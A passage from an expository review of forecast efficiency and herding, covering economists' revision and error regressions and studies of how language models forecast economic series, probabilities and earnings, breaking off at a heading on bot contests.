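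The two economists warn against making too much of this. They chose those four variables because earlier studies had found that they worked, and anyone who tries enough variables will find one that seems to predict errors. It is also easy to read too much into a test that finds no inefficiency. A discussion under *The track record of survey-based macroeconomic forecasting* notes that researchers can check for particular kinds of inefficiency but can hardly prove that a forecast is efficient. For both reasons, economists prefer tests in which they choose the variable on theoretical grounds, and the best candidate is the forecaster's own revision to the forecast.

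### Revisions that predict later revisions

A forecaster who expects to lower a growth forecast next month should lower it today. If a bank cuts its forecast for growth in 2027 from 3.0% to 2.6%, then 2.3%, then 2.1%, and its forecasts for other years follow similar paths, clients can guess the next revision.

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, made this into a test. Let r be the revision, the latest forecast for a fixed target minus the previous forecast for the same target:

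r_t = c + k × r_{t−1} + error

In an efficient forecast, k is zero. Nordhaus called this weak efficiency because it only requires forecasters to make full use of their own past forecasts. In forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, 50 of 51 tests showed a positive correlation between successive revisions. The tests were probably not independent, since one oil shock could affect many of them, but by chance only about half would be positive. The forecasters were adjusting their forecasts to news too gradually.

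The test doesn't use outcomes, so a researcher can run it before the target date and doesn't have to decide which vintage of the data to use. But a forecaster who reacts to news only once, and too weakly, would pass it. To detect this, a researcher has to compare forecast revisions with forecast errors.

### The consensus underreacts

Coibion and Gorodnichenko, whose paper appeared in its final form in 2015, regressed the error of the consensus forecast on its latest revision:

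outcome − F_t = c + b × (F_t − F_{t−1}) + error

F_t is the current consensus forecast, and F_{t−1} is the consensus forecast for the same target a quarter earlier. If b is positive, the consensus tends to be too low after it has risen and too high after it has fallen, so it underreacts to news. If b is negative, it overreacts.

For US inflation, b was 1.23. When the panel raised its forecast from 3% to 4%, inflation came in at about 5.2% on average (leaving out the constant). The forecast should have risen by 2.2 points but rose by only 1, about 45% of the way.

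The missing 55% has an interpretation. Suppose that the consensus is a mixture of E_t, the best forecast given everything known today, and its own previous value, with a share λ of old information:

F_t = (1 − λ)E_t + λF_{t−1}

Solving for E_t and subtracting F_t gives

E_t − F_t = (λ / (1 − λ)) × (F_t − F_{t−1})

The outcome differs from E_t only by unpredictable news, so b = λ/(1 − λ) and therefore λ = b/(1 + b). With b at 1.23, λ is 0.55.

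Two different explanations lead to this formula. In the first, forecasters update only occasionally, and λ is the share who did not update this quarter. The average forecaster would then update every six to seven months. In the second, everyone updates continually but sees only noisy indicators, so each forecaster sensibly keeps some weight on the old forecast. The standard error of b is 0.50, so λ could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7.

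A third explanation is that forecasters know better but revise slowly to avoid looking erratic to their clients. Sacrificing some accuracy to keep revisions small would also make b positive in the regression. But Coibion and Gorodnichenko found similar results for consumers and for inflation expectations derived from financial markets, where nobody has a reputation for consistency to protect. They also found that the sluggishness disappeared shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when everyone saw the same shock at once, which fits the explanations based on limited attention or noisy indicators.

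Once they included the revision in the regression, past inflation, interest rates and oil prices were no longer significant predictors of errors, though unemployment still was. Correcting the consensus may still bring little practical gain. They cite a 2010 calculation by Crowe that the correction would have reduced the mean squared error of consensus forecasts by about 5% between 2007 and 2009. The panel's members could not have made this correction, because they don't see the panel's average until after they answer.

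### Individuals overreact

If each forecaster uses information rationally, the regression should give zero when a researcher runs it on individuals, even if it gives a positive number for the consensus. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, ran both versions on 22 series of forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and a Blue Chip survey. For the consensus, b was positive in 17 of the 22. For individuals it was negative in 14. A selection from the Survey of Professional Forecasters:

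| Forecast of | b for the consensus | b for individuals |
|---|---|---|
| GDP before inflation | 0.56 | −0.22 |
| Industrial production | 0.71 | −0.16 |
| Consumer prices | 0.29 | −0.19 |
| Ten-year interest rate | −0.02 | −0.19 |
| Unemployment | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Three-month interest rate | 0.60 | 0.27 |

Individual forecasters underreacted to news about unemployment and short-term interest rates, so overreaction is common but not universal. In the model Bordalo and colleagues fit to the data, forecasters react about 50% more strongly to news than they should.

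Every member of a panel can overreact while their average underreacts, as a small example shows. Inflation varies around 2% with a standard deviation of 1 point, and everyone starts by forecasting 2%. Each forecaster then sees a private indicator, which is the coming inflation rate plus noise that has a variance of 3 and differs from person to person. The best response is to move a quarter of the way towards the indicator, since 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25, but these forecasters move 40% of the way.

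- One forecaster sees an indicator of 6% and goes from 2% to 3.6%. Given that indicator, inflation will be 3% on average, so the forecast has risen by 1.6 points and is 0.6 points too high. The individual b is −0.6/1.6, or about −0.4.
- If inflation does turn out to be 3%, the indicators of a large panel average 3%, because the noise cancels. The consensus goes from 2% to 2.4%, which is 0.6 points too low after a rise of 0.4. The consensus b is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5.

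Each forecaster reacts too much to their own indicator but not at all to anyone else's. The average of all the indicators is far more reliable than any one of them, so forecasts should respond to it much more strongly. The survey data fit this account, because forecasters often disagree even about the direction of the news. For most series, in more than half of quarters, fewer than 80% of the panel revised their forecasts in the same direction.

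Random noise in the forecasts can look like overreaction, because a forecast that is too high by accident raises the revision and lowers the error. If a perfect forecaster's revisions have a standard deviation of 1, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every forecast gives b = −0.25/1.5, or about −0.17, in the regression. That is close to several of the figures for individuals in the table. To check for this, Bordalo and colleagues compared errors at one horizon with revisions at another, so that noise in one forecast would not affect both, and found that the errors were still predictable.

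### Large and small news

A single b also assumes that forecasters treat all news alike. Larsen-Hallock, Rej and Thesmar (2022) examined 63,601 consensus analyst forecasts of companies' sales growth in *Expectations Formation with Fat-tailed Processes*. The forecasts moved too little when revisions were of ordinary size and too far when they were very large. A straight line fitted to such data could have a slope near zero, which would hide both errors.

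In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreacted to weak signals and underreacted to strong ones, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. This seems to be the reverse of the previous result, but a large piece of news can be a weak signal. An extreme jump in sales usually has a temporary cause, such as a one-off order, so it is a poor guide to next year's growth. Both results could occur if people use roughly the same rule for all news and don't adjust enough for how informative it is.

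### One AI model or an average of several

A developer who finds that an AI system underreacts needs to know whether the test used one model's forecasts or an average of several. If several agents search separately and read different articles, their average should underreact even when each agent is rational, for the same reason that the panel's consensus does. The remedy is to move the average further from its starting point, as the final adjustment in Bridgewater's system does, rather than to retrain the agents to react more strongly, which would make each agent's forecasts worse.

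If all the agents read the same articles, averaging their forecasts mainly removes random variation, and the average shows how the model responds to news. A single run is the least suitable for the test, because random variation between runs looks like overreaction. A researcher can avoid this problem by running the model twice on each date and taking the revisions from one series of runs and the errors from the other. Random variation that is independent between the two series then no longer creates a correlation between revisions and errors.

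The model must also stay the same throughout. If the developer installs a new version between two forecasts, the revision will reflect both the news and the upgrade.

### How far a probability should move

Probabilities should follow the same rule. An efficient forecaster who gives an event a 30% chance today may give it 50% or 10% next week, but the forecaster's best guess today of next week's figure should be 30%.

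This rule also limits how much a probability should move in total. If the forecaster is rational, the squared changes in the probability should add up, on average, to p(1 − p), where p is the first probability. The sum includes the final step to 0 or 100% when the outcome is known. For a forecast that starts at 30%, the expected total is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

The proof relies on the rule that one change doesn't predict another. The products of different changes then average zero, so the sum of the squared changes is on average equal to the square of the whole distance from the first forecast to the outcome. That distance is 0.7 if the event happens and 0.3 if not:

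0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.147 + 0.063 = 0.21

| Path of the forecast | Total squared movement |
|---|---|
| 30%, then 0% | 0.09 |
| 30%, then 100% | 0.49 |
| 30%, 50%, 80%, 100% | 0.17 |
| 30%, 60%, 30%, 60%, 30%, 0% | 0.45 |

A single question can't show whether a forecaster updates rationally, because even an ideal forecaster's total squared movement varies from question to question. Over many questions, an average well above 0.21 suggests overreaction or noise, and an average well below it suggests that the forecaster moves too little or too gradually. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, developed statistical tests from this principle. They also apply it to periods that end before the outcome is known. If the average of p(1 − p), which measures uncertainty, falls from 0.21 to 0.18 over a month, a rational forecaster's squared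 movement that month should average 0.03. Wide swings with little reduction in uncertainty suggest that the forecaster is not learning much.

The test would penalize an AI system whose answers contain a fresh random error each day. If each answer is off by a random 3 percentage points, the errors add 0.0018 to the total movement per daily change, on average. Over 100 days they add 0.18, which nearly doubles the movement expected of a forecast that started at 30%, even if there is no news.

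Too much movement can also come from poorly calibrated first forecasts. If a forecaster gives 30% to events that happen half of the time and never changes the forecast until the outcome is known, the total averages 0.29, even though the forecaster did not overreact to anything. A researcher should therefore check the calibration of the first forecasts before attributing the movement to overreaction.

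Questions with deadlines can also mislead researchers. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening in the next ten weeks and is equally likely in each of them. If the first week passes without it, the probability should drop to 18.4%. There is a 98% chance of that small drop and a 2% chance of a jump to 100%, so the expected change is zero. But a researcher who looks only at questions that are still open will see the drops and none of the jumps, and will wrongly conclude that the forecaster's revisions are predictable.

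### Consistency checks

Other failures of rationality can be seen on the day of the forecast. For example, the probabilities given to an event and its opposite may not add up to 100%. An event also cannot be more likely to happen by June than by the following December, inflation cannot be more likely to exceed 4% than to exceed 3%, and the probability that two events both happen cannot be higher than the probability of either one.

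Breaking these rules makes forecasts less accurate whatever happens. If a system gives 70% to an event and 40% to its opposite, its squared errors add up to 0.25 if the event happens and 0.85 if it doesn't. Taking 5 points off each probability gives 65% and 35%, which lowers the totals to 0.245 and 0.845. The total falls by 0.005 in both cases, so we can tell that the corrected pair is better before we know the outcome.

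One of these checks is a test of efficiency that can be run immediately. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities the system would give after each possible piece of news, weighted by how likely the news is. Suppose a system puts the chance of a weak employment report at 40%, and the chance of an interest-rate cut at 80% if the report is weak and 30% if it is not. Its current probability of a cut should be 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%. If it answers 60%, its own probabilities imply that it will lower its forecast on average. Nordhaus's test checks for this kind of predictability in a record of past revisions.

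Passing consistency checks is weak evidence of skill. A system can pass the simplest checks by answering every yes-or-no question with the base rate for its topic, and the opposite question with 100% minus that rate, even if it uses no other information about the question. The checks are most useful for finding faults quickly, since a developer can generate thousands of related questions in an afternoon.

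### Language models reading the news

*Surveying Generative AI's Economic Expectations* (Bybee, 2023) is an early study of how a language model responds to economic news. Bybee gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 300 random Wall Street Journal articles for each month from 1984 to 2021, and asked whether the news in each article would raise or lower each of 14 quantities, such as consumer prices, with "uncertain" as a third option. The monthly index was the number of "increase" answers minus the number of "decrease" answers, divided by the sum of the two.

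The index correlated with revisions in the Survey of Professional Forecasters for all but two of the economic series. Bybee ran Coibion and Gorodnichenko's regression with the index and found the same underreaction as in the survey. For the stock market, the index followed recent returns, as investors' expectations do, and tended to be high before poor returns.

The articles came from the model's training period, so leakage is a worry. Bybee found that the index was still correlated with surveys on articles from after September 2021. It also followed the panel's revisions more closely than the actual outcomes, while a model that remembered the outcomes would do the opposite. But the index counts directions rather than forecasting in percentage points, and for consumer prices 86% of the answers were "uncertain". It also averages hundreds of answers that are each based on one article, so its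 underreaction is weak evidence of how a model would use all the articles together.

In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with a small open model and got broadly similar correlations for 13 of the 14 quantities. The exception was the three-month interest rate. In the 2008 financial crisis, the model predicted that the rate would rise while the professionals predicted a fall, because the model's reasoning left out the central bank's rate cuts. A forecaster who gives the news the right weight can still make predictable errors if they have a wrong idea of how the economy works.

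### Language models and simulated series

Experiments with invented numbers avoid leakage altogether, and the researcher knows the best possible forecast. Two studies adapted an experiment that Afrouzi and colleagues had run on people, in which each value of a series depends on the last:

x_t = ρ × x_{t−1} + noise

The noise has a standard deviation of 20. The persistence ρ is the share of each value that carries over to the next. When ρ is 0, the series is pure noise and the best forecast is always 0. When ρ is 1, the series is a random walk and the best forecast is the latest value. People in the original experiment overreacted, most of all when persistence was low.

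Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, gave Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, 40 past values of a series as text and asked how the series would change over the next one and two periods. They regressed the model's errors on its revisions, then repeated the test with a warning against extrapolating recent trends, and again after fine-tuning (further training on examples). The table gives b for each test.

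| Persistence | Original model | With a warning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.456 | −0.438 | −0.073 |
| 0.2 | −0.448 | −0.344 | −0.059 |
| 0.4 | −0.365 | −0.286 | −0.068 |
| 0.6 | −0.362 | −0.224 | −0.045 |
| 0.8 | −0.315 | −0.155 | −0.003 |
| 1 | −0.260 | −0.150 | −0.027 |

The original model overreacted at all six levels of persistence. At a persistence of 0, when it raised its forecast by 10 points, the outcome was on average about 4.6 points below the forecast. Telling the model that it was a sophisticated rational investor made almost no difference. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned the model on about 30,000 examples, each paired with the best possible forecast. They adjusted a small set of added parameters, at a cost of a few hundred dollars. After fine-tuning, the remaining bias was not statistically significant.

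The forecasts show the problem more clearly than b does. When the series was pure noise, the original model's one-step forecasts should have stayed near 0, but their standard deviation was 19, almost as large as that of the series. Someone who had to estimate the average and the persistence from 40 values would produce forecasts with a standard deviation of only 4 or 5. After fine-tuning, the standard deviation of the model's forecasts was 4, so the model had learned about as much as the data allowed.

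The model's two-step forecasts remained poor, averaging 6 instead of 0, with a standard deviation of 12. This helped the model on the test, because poor earlier forecasts make the revisions larger, which pulls b towards zero. If the two-step forecasts had been perfect and the one-step forecasts unchanged, b would have been close to −1. The regression can detect predictable errors, but b is a bad measure of how much they reduce accuracy.

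Gao and colleagues also asked the model to forecast monthly returns on shares in large US companies from the previous 12 months of returns, without names or dates. When the latest month's return was 10 percentage points higher, the original model's forecast for the next month was 3.9 points higher, but the actual return was about half a point lower. After fine-tuning on data from 2001 to 2011, the same difference lowered the forecast by 1.2 points, which was the right direction but more than twice the actual reversal in the test period.

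Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, got a more favorable result. They showed the models past values as a chart and estimated the persistence implied by each model's forecasts. For one-step-ahead forecasts, the persistence implied by GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro was close to the true value at every level of persistence. Forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which the study classes as smaller models, implied too much persistence, as people's forecasts do.

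The three larger models made the same mistake when forecasting five steps ahead. The best forecast at that distance is the latest value multiplied by ρ⁵, so a modest error about persistence (ρ) changes the forecast a lot. If the latest value is 50 and persistence is 0.6, the best forecast is about 4, but a forecaster who believes persistence is 0.8 would say about 16. Telling the models what kind of process had generated the series made their short-term forecasts worse, though the same information makes no difference to people's forecasts.

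### Why the experiments disagree

The studies used different models, and Bini and colleagues found that the choice of model matters. The studies also presented the task differently. Gao and colleagues asked for the next change, which encourages the model to start from the latest value. If that value is 30 and the series is pure noise around zero, the right answer is a fall of 30, and a cautious forecast of little change assumes that the value is permanent. Gao and colleagues chose this wording because people looking at a chart also seem to start from the latest value.

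The two studies also use different measures, so the same forecasts could look rational in one and biased in the other. A model whose forecasts scattered at random around the right average response would show the correct persistence in Bini and colleagues' test, because the scatter averages out, but it would seem to overreact in a regression of errors on revisions. Forecasts that were pure noise would give a b of about −0.5, not far from the original Qwen model's −0.456. The share-price results suggest that scatter was not Qwen's only problem, since its forecasts followed recent returns closely.

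None of these models is current. Those that Bini and colleagues tested date from 2023 and 2024, and a modern system can write a short program to estimate the persistence instead of guessing it. The experiments show how a language model may handle a bare series of numbers, which matters for questions about whether an economic statistic will rise. They are much weaker evidence about elections or wars, where a forecaster must judge what an event means and no formula gives the right response. The single nowcasting agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed some sign of overreaction on real data, since it predicted surprises larger than the actual ones. But testing how a system reacts to real events requires saved forecasts on live questions, repeated as the news arrives.

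### Learning and structural change

The main objection to all tests on past errors is that they use knowledge the forecasters didn't have. Imagine that inflation is 8% and a new central bank governor promises to bring it down to 4%. Similar promises have succeeded half the time, so a sensible economist lowers the forecast to 6%. Inflation then falls to 4%. The forecast was lowered by 2 points and was still 2 points too high, which looks like underreaction. If the promise had failed, the forecast would have been 2 points too low. Over many such episodes the errors would average zero, but a researcher studying one country may have only one episode.

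*Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* goes further and argues that the economy changes in ways that nobody can foresee or even attach probabilities to. On this view, forecasters' errors follow patterns within a period, but the patterns change from one period to the next, so a rational forecaster could not have learned to correct them. Coibion and Gorodnichenko's own estimates of sluggishness also changed, falling through the 1970s to a low around 1983 and 1984 and rising since. They attribute this to forecasters having less reason to follow the news closely when the economy is calm. Critics can take the same estimates as evidence that forecasters have no fixed habit to correct.

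The experiments are a good reply to the strongest form of the objection, because people still overreact when nothing about the simulated series changes. Learning about a new economic regime also can't easily explain why, across many different series, individual forecasters overreact to news while their average forecast underreacts. But this evidence supports the existence of a bias better than it supports any particular estimate of its size. The estimate of 1.23 for US inflation may depend heavily on the rise of inflation in the 1970s and its fall in the 1980s.

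A client can test whether the correction is useful by estimating it on earlier forecasts and applying it to later ones. If it reduces the later errors, the pattern was stable enough to use, whether or not the forecasters were irrational. AI systems are easier to test this way than economists because their records grow faster and cover many subjects, so a single surprise is less likely to dominate the result. A researcher can also run a frozen model with and without one news article and measure how the forecast changes, which is impossible with a person who has already read the article.

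## Herding and shared errors

Panels of forecasters often agree closely and then all turn out wrong. One possible reason is herding, which means moving a forecast away from one's own best estimate and towards other people's forecasts. The best estimate already includes anything the forecaster can learn from others. Suppose an economist's model predicts growth of 3%, but forty colleagues expect 2%, and the economist sensibly concludes that 2.3% is most likely. Publishing 2.3% is learning from colleagues, whereas publishing 2.1% to avoid standing out is herding. Publishing 2.6% to attract attention is anti-herding.

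### Ten economists who all forecast 2%

If ten economists all forecast growth of 2%, they may have copied one another, read the same statistics, used similar models, or found good reasons to trust the other forecasts. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models forecasters who all have the same information. If employers reward only accuracy, every forecaster in the model gives the same number, so forecasters who agree completely may all be honest.

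A large shared error doesn't prove copying either, since an unforeseen banking crisis would make all ten forecasts too high even if the economists had worked independently.

Some researchers have treated forecasts that are close together but far from the outcome as a strong sign of herding. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) shows that honest forecasters produce the same pattern when their private information is poor. Suppose growth averages 2% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and each economist has a private indicator that equals the coming growth rate plus noise with a standard deviation of 6 points. The best forecast then moves only a tenth of the way from 2% towards the indicator. Honest forecasts will typically be 0.6 points from their average and 1.9 points from the outcome.

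To show copying, a researcher needs to know what the economists would have forecast without seeing one another's forecasts, and dated drafts would help. If the drafts ranged from 1% to 3.5% and all moved to 2% after a well-known bank published that figure, the economists clearly responded to the bank. But the bank may have known more than they did, and the move was herding only if they gave up useful information of their own. In that case, over many such episodes, outcomes would tend to fall on the same side of each economist's published forecast as that economist's draft.

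### Incentives to shade and to exaggerate

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2001), in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*, set out two theories of why forecasters might not report their best estimates. (The final version appeared in 2006.)

In one theory, forecasters want clients to think they are well informed. Suppose everyone knows that growth is usually about 2%. An economist has a private indicator of 6% that deserves a weight of a quarter, so the best forecast is 3%. Clients who expect honesty can work backwards from a forecast of 3% to the indicator of 6%, and they will later judge the economist by how close that indicator was to actual growth. The economist expects growth of 3%, so wants clients to believe the indicator was 3%. Publishing a forecast of 2.25% achieves this, because an honest economist with an indicator of 3% would publish the same number.

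Once clients expect this shading, they correct for it and it stops working, but the economist can no longer convey a precise message. Marinovic and colleagues describe an outcome in which clients can believe the economist about whether the economist's information is above or below the consensus, but not about how far. Forecasts become vaguer but are not biased towards the consensus.

In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested the theory in a laboratory. People who wanted to seem well informed reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain. The theory predicts this, because people then have no safe common view to shade their reports towards. Some of the participants' other behavior did not fit the standard theory.

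In the other theory, forecasters compete for a prize that goes only to the most accurate. Suppose 40 economists agree that growth has a 25% chance of being 1%, a 50% chance of being 2% and a 25% chance of being 3%. Those who forecast correctly share a prize of $1,000. If everyone forecasts 2%, each can expect $12.50. A single economist who switches to 3% can expect $250. Others will follow until 10 economists forecast 1%, 20 forecast 2% and 10 forecast 3%, at which point everyone can expect $25. The forecasts then have the same distribution as the possible outcomes, as Laster and colleagues found in their model. The economists appear to disagree even though they agree on the probabilities.

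Laster and colleagues describe two such prizes. *Business Week* printed a profile and photograph of its most accurate forecaster, and Blue Chip's publisher honored its winner at an annual dinner. When the president nominated Lawrence Meyer to the Federal Reserve Board in 1996, newspapers noted that his firm had twice produced the top Blue Chip forecast. Most forecasters also have clients who value steady accuracy, so they face both incentives, which can cancel out only by coincidence.

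### Who departs from the consensus

If publicity encourages exaggeration, the forecasters who depend on it most should stray furthest from the consensus. Laster and colleagues tested this with 1,197 forecasts of US growth that 129 organizations gave to Blue Chip between 1976 and 1995. Forecasts from independent forecasters, who need publicity to find clients, differed from the consensus by an average of 0.82 percentage points. The average was 0.37 points for industrial companies, which use forecasts mainly for their own planning. Mitchell and Pearce found a similar pattern in *The Wall Street Journal*'s panel, where independent forecasters' predictions of interest and exchange rates seemed more radical than those from financial institutions.

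Forecasters generally lost accuracy by departing from the consensus, which was more accurate over the whole period than all but one of the 38 firms with long records. But independent forecasters may also have had poorer models or different information, so the evidence that they departed from the consensus deliberately is indirect.

Tilman Ehrbeck and Robert Waldmann tested another strategic theory in 1996. Clients can see a forecaster's habits before they see the outcome, so a weak forecaster might imitate the habits of able ones. Accurate forecasters made smaller revisions, so imitators should have revised too little. According to the abstract quoted in *The track record of survey-based macroeconomic forecasting*, the forecasts were instead biased in directions typical of inaccurate forecasters. Ehrbeck and Waldmann rejected the strategic theory and considered psychological explanations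 more consistent with the data. They found that when a forecaster of US Treasury bill rates went 0.1 percentage points above the previous month's consensus, between 0.056 and 0.079 points of that turned out to be error. Laster and colleagues reply that a forecaster can also build a reputation by occasionally being right when others are wrong, which would reward departing from the consensus.

A forecaster's age may also affect herding. Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, found that forecasters in the *Business Week* survey became more radical and less accurate as they grew older and more established. Lamont, who had worked for a forecasting firm, told *The University of Chicago Magazine* that forecasters "get paid for" their reputation. An unusual forecast that fails may hurt a young economist with no record more than a well-known one. Marinovic and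 colleagues cite studies that fit this account, in which less experienced stock analysts herd more.

But when Stark (1997) ran the same test on the Philadelphia Fed's panel, in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, the results contradicted Lamont's. Stark argued that a difference in how the two surveys work could explain both results. One difference is that *Business Week* printed forecasters' names and the Philadelphia Fed does not, so forecasters on the Fed's panel have less reputation at stake.

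Anonymity should then make forecasts more honest, so comparing named and anonymous surveys should reveal strategic behavior. In practice, the comparison is hard to interpret. Marinovic and colleagues found that forecasts in the anonymous survey were even more spread out than those in *Business Week*, and people in the industry told them that forecasters often send the same numbers to both.

They also estimated how much weight economists in *Business Week* gave to their own information in 1,318 growth forecasts from 1972 to 2004. The best weight was 0.13 and the actual weight was 0.27. An economist whose private indicator was 3 points above the common view should have moved the forecast by 0.4 points but moved it by 0.8. This is evidence of exaggeration, but the estimate assumes that everyone starts from the same expectation every year, so news that raised all the forecasts together would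 count as private information. Overconfidence could produce the same result without any strategy.

### On which side of the forecast outcomes fall

Dan Bernhardt, Murillo Campello and Edward Kutsoati proposed a test in 2006 that doesn't require knowing anyone's private information. A herder stops too close to the consensus, so outcomes tend to fall beyond the forecast, on the side away from the consensus. Let f be the forecast, c the consensus that the forecaster could see at the time, and x the outcome. The test can be written as

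H = ½ × [P(x > f when f > c) + P(x < f when f < c)]

An honest forecaster should have an H of about 50%. Suppose the consensus is 2%, the forecaster's best estimate is 3%, and the possible outcomes follow a bell curve around 3% with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point.

| Published forecast | Behavior | Chance that the outcome is higher |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Herding | 69% |
| 3% | Honest | 50% |
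| 3.5% | Anti-herding | 31% |

Averaging the two halves protects the test from shocks that affect everyone. If growth is unexpectedly strong, outcomes may exceed 70% of the forecasts above the consensus but fall short of only 30% of those below it, and the average is still 50%. The test can't help with the ten economists at 2%, because none of them is above or below the consensus.

Bernhardt and colleagues applied their test to stock analysts' forecasts of company earnings and found anti-herding, meaning that the analysts moved too far from the consensus in the direction of their own information. Random noise in the forecasts can produce the same result, as it can in tests for overreaction. The result is therefore good evidence that analysts as a group did not stay too close to the consensus, but it doesn't show that they exaggerated on purpose.

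*Do financial analysts herd* uses a different test and finds strong evidence that analysts have an incentive to herd. The test is based on a theory that, as the number of forecasters grows, their forecasts get closer together if each forecaster gains by moving towards the others, and spread out if each gains by moving away. Both findings could be right if analysts have an incentive to herd but are so overconfident that they still end up too far from the consensus.

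Herding can also be hard to separate from learning. *Balancing Act* studied analysts who were at a disadvantage in obtaining private information about companies. Those who herded became more accurate, but share prices reacted less to their forecasts. Under the strict definition, a move towards the consensus that improves accuracy is at least partly learning, but it still makes the forecast less useful to a client who can already see the consensus.

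### Correlated errors between language models

AI systems can make the same mistakes without seeing one another's forecasts, because they learn from much of the same public text and may read the same news. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* used a single search agent, built on GPT-4o, to collect the articles for each event, and then gave every model the same extracts and market prices. This makes it easier to compare the models' reasoning, but if the search agent misses a key article, every model misses it.

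In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved Metaculus questions, giving them each question and its background but no news articles. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini, an average of 0.77. Without the questions whose answers the models had probably memorized, the average was 0.78. All three models overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

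Spiro concludes that the three models are "a single oracle with noise". That is too strong, because errors on yes-or-no questions are correlated even when nobody has made a mistake. Two forecasters who correctly give every coin toss a 50% chance of heads will have identical errors, and so a correlation of 1. The published scores also imply that two of Spiro's models typically differed by 24 to 29 percentage points on the same question, which is more than "a single oracle" suggests. Spiro compares the models' correlation of 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between people, but those come from earlier research. A fairer comparison would use individual people's forecasts on the same 568 questions.

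The models could not have been herding, because they answered separately. Their shared errors could come from common training data, similar preference training or similar designs, but Spiro's study does not separate these causes.

Spiro also looked for signs that the models' mistakes had spread to people. On 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the human crowd's forecasts later moved towards the models' answers, with a correlation of 0.20. But both the crowd and the models tended to move towards the truth. After Spiro allowed for this, a model answer 50 points above the crowd's earlier forecast was associated with a statistically insignificant rise of only about 1 point in the crowd's forecast (p = 0.36).

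This is weak evidence that people were unaffected. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Spiro calculates that it would need about 500 questions. The models were also from 2025, but the crowd's forecasts were from early 2023, when anyone who consulted ChatGPT was using an older model that may have given different answers.

In a third test, Spiro compared the topics on which people and models were biased. The correlation between the two patterns was 0.87 before ChatGPT and −0.28 afterwards. Spiro suggests that the models learned human biases from their training text, which would explain why the patterns were similar before anyone could consult the models. Neither figure is reliable, because the test covered only five topics and the later period had only 60 questions.

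### Preference training and simulated markets

Developers usually finish training a language model by rewarding the kinds of answers that human or AI judges prefer. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this leads models to make the same mistakes. The models chose between a right and a wrong answer to questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

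The best evidence that preference training makes copies of a model err more alike comes from Tulu 3, a family of open models whose developers released versions from before and after that training. The error correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 after preference training in the model with 8 billion parameters, and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the model with 70 billion. At each size, the two versions share the same earlier training, so preference training is the likely cause of the increase.

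The correlation partly measures consistency, which is often desirable. A model that always gave the same answer to the same question would have a correlation of 1 with its own copies, whether it was usually right or usually wrong. The larger model's accuracy rose from 68% to 78% at the same stage.

Begin and colleagues also put ten copies of another model, Llama 3.1 8B, in a simulated prediction market, where each copy saw the current price before trading. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so together they gave only about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters. The market got 67.6% of the answers right and a single copy alone got 70.2%, a difference well within the margin of error.

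Most of the shared error was not herding, because it existed before any copy saw a price. Copies of the same model that answered alone already had an error correlation of 0.59, and the correlation in markets varied between 0.60 and 0.70 across experiments. Mixing different models helped more than adding copies. Across four model families, the correlation averaged 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Giving the copies different roles, such as skeptic or subject expert, reduced the correlation between them from 0.60 to 0.44.

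These results may not carry over to forecasting. The questions had known answers, and many were chosen because people get them wrong. All the models were small or old by late 2026.

Preference training could also encourage something closer to herding. Marinovic and colleagues point out that if clients never saw the outcome, forecasters who cared only about their reputation would always repeat the common view. Judges who rate a model's forecast before anyone knows the outcome are in the same position as those clients. If they reward forecasts that sound reasonable, they may teach the model to stay near the conventional answer. Begin and colleagues' experiment doesn't test this, because its questions had no consensus forecast to move towards.

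### Earnings forecasts tied to the consensus

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, studied language models that could see a real consensus. They gave 13 models companies' quarterly reports and asked for the next quarter's earnings per share, either as the model's own forecast or as an adjustment to the average of the analysts' forecasts. Asking for an adjustment raised the share of forecasts inside the analysts' range from 41.1% to 59.5%, but also increased the average error.

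The models saw the consensus in both formats, but only the second told them to start from the analysts' average and keep the adjustment close to zero unless the report gave strong evidence. When they herded, they were following an instruction, so the experiment doesn't show how they would use a consensus without that instruction.

The size of the increase in error is also doubtful. Wang and colleagues report a rise of 10.8, apparently in dollars per share, although the format limited adjustments to 3 dollars in either direction. The comparison with individual analysts is easier to interpret. In the second format, the models beat the best analyst 7.4 percentage points less often and the median analyst about as often as in the first. The second format also didn't make the models more alike. Their average positions within the analysts' forecasts ranged from the 37th to the 49th percentile in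 the first format and from the 30th to the 75th in the second.

### Contests between bots

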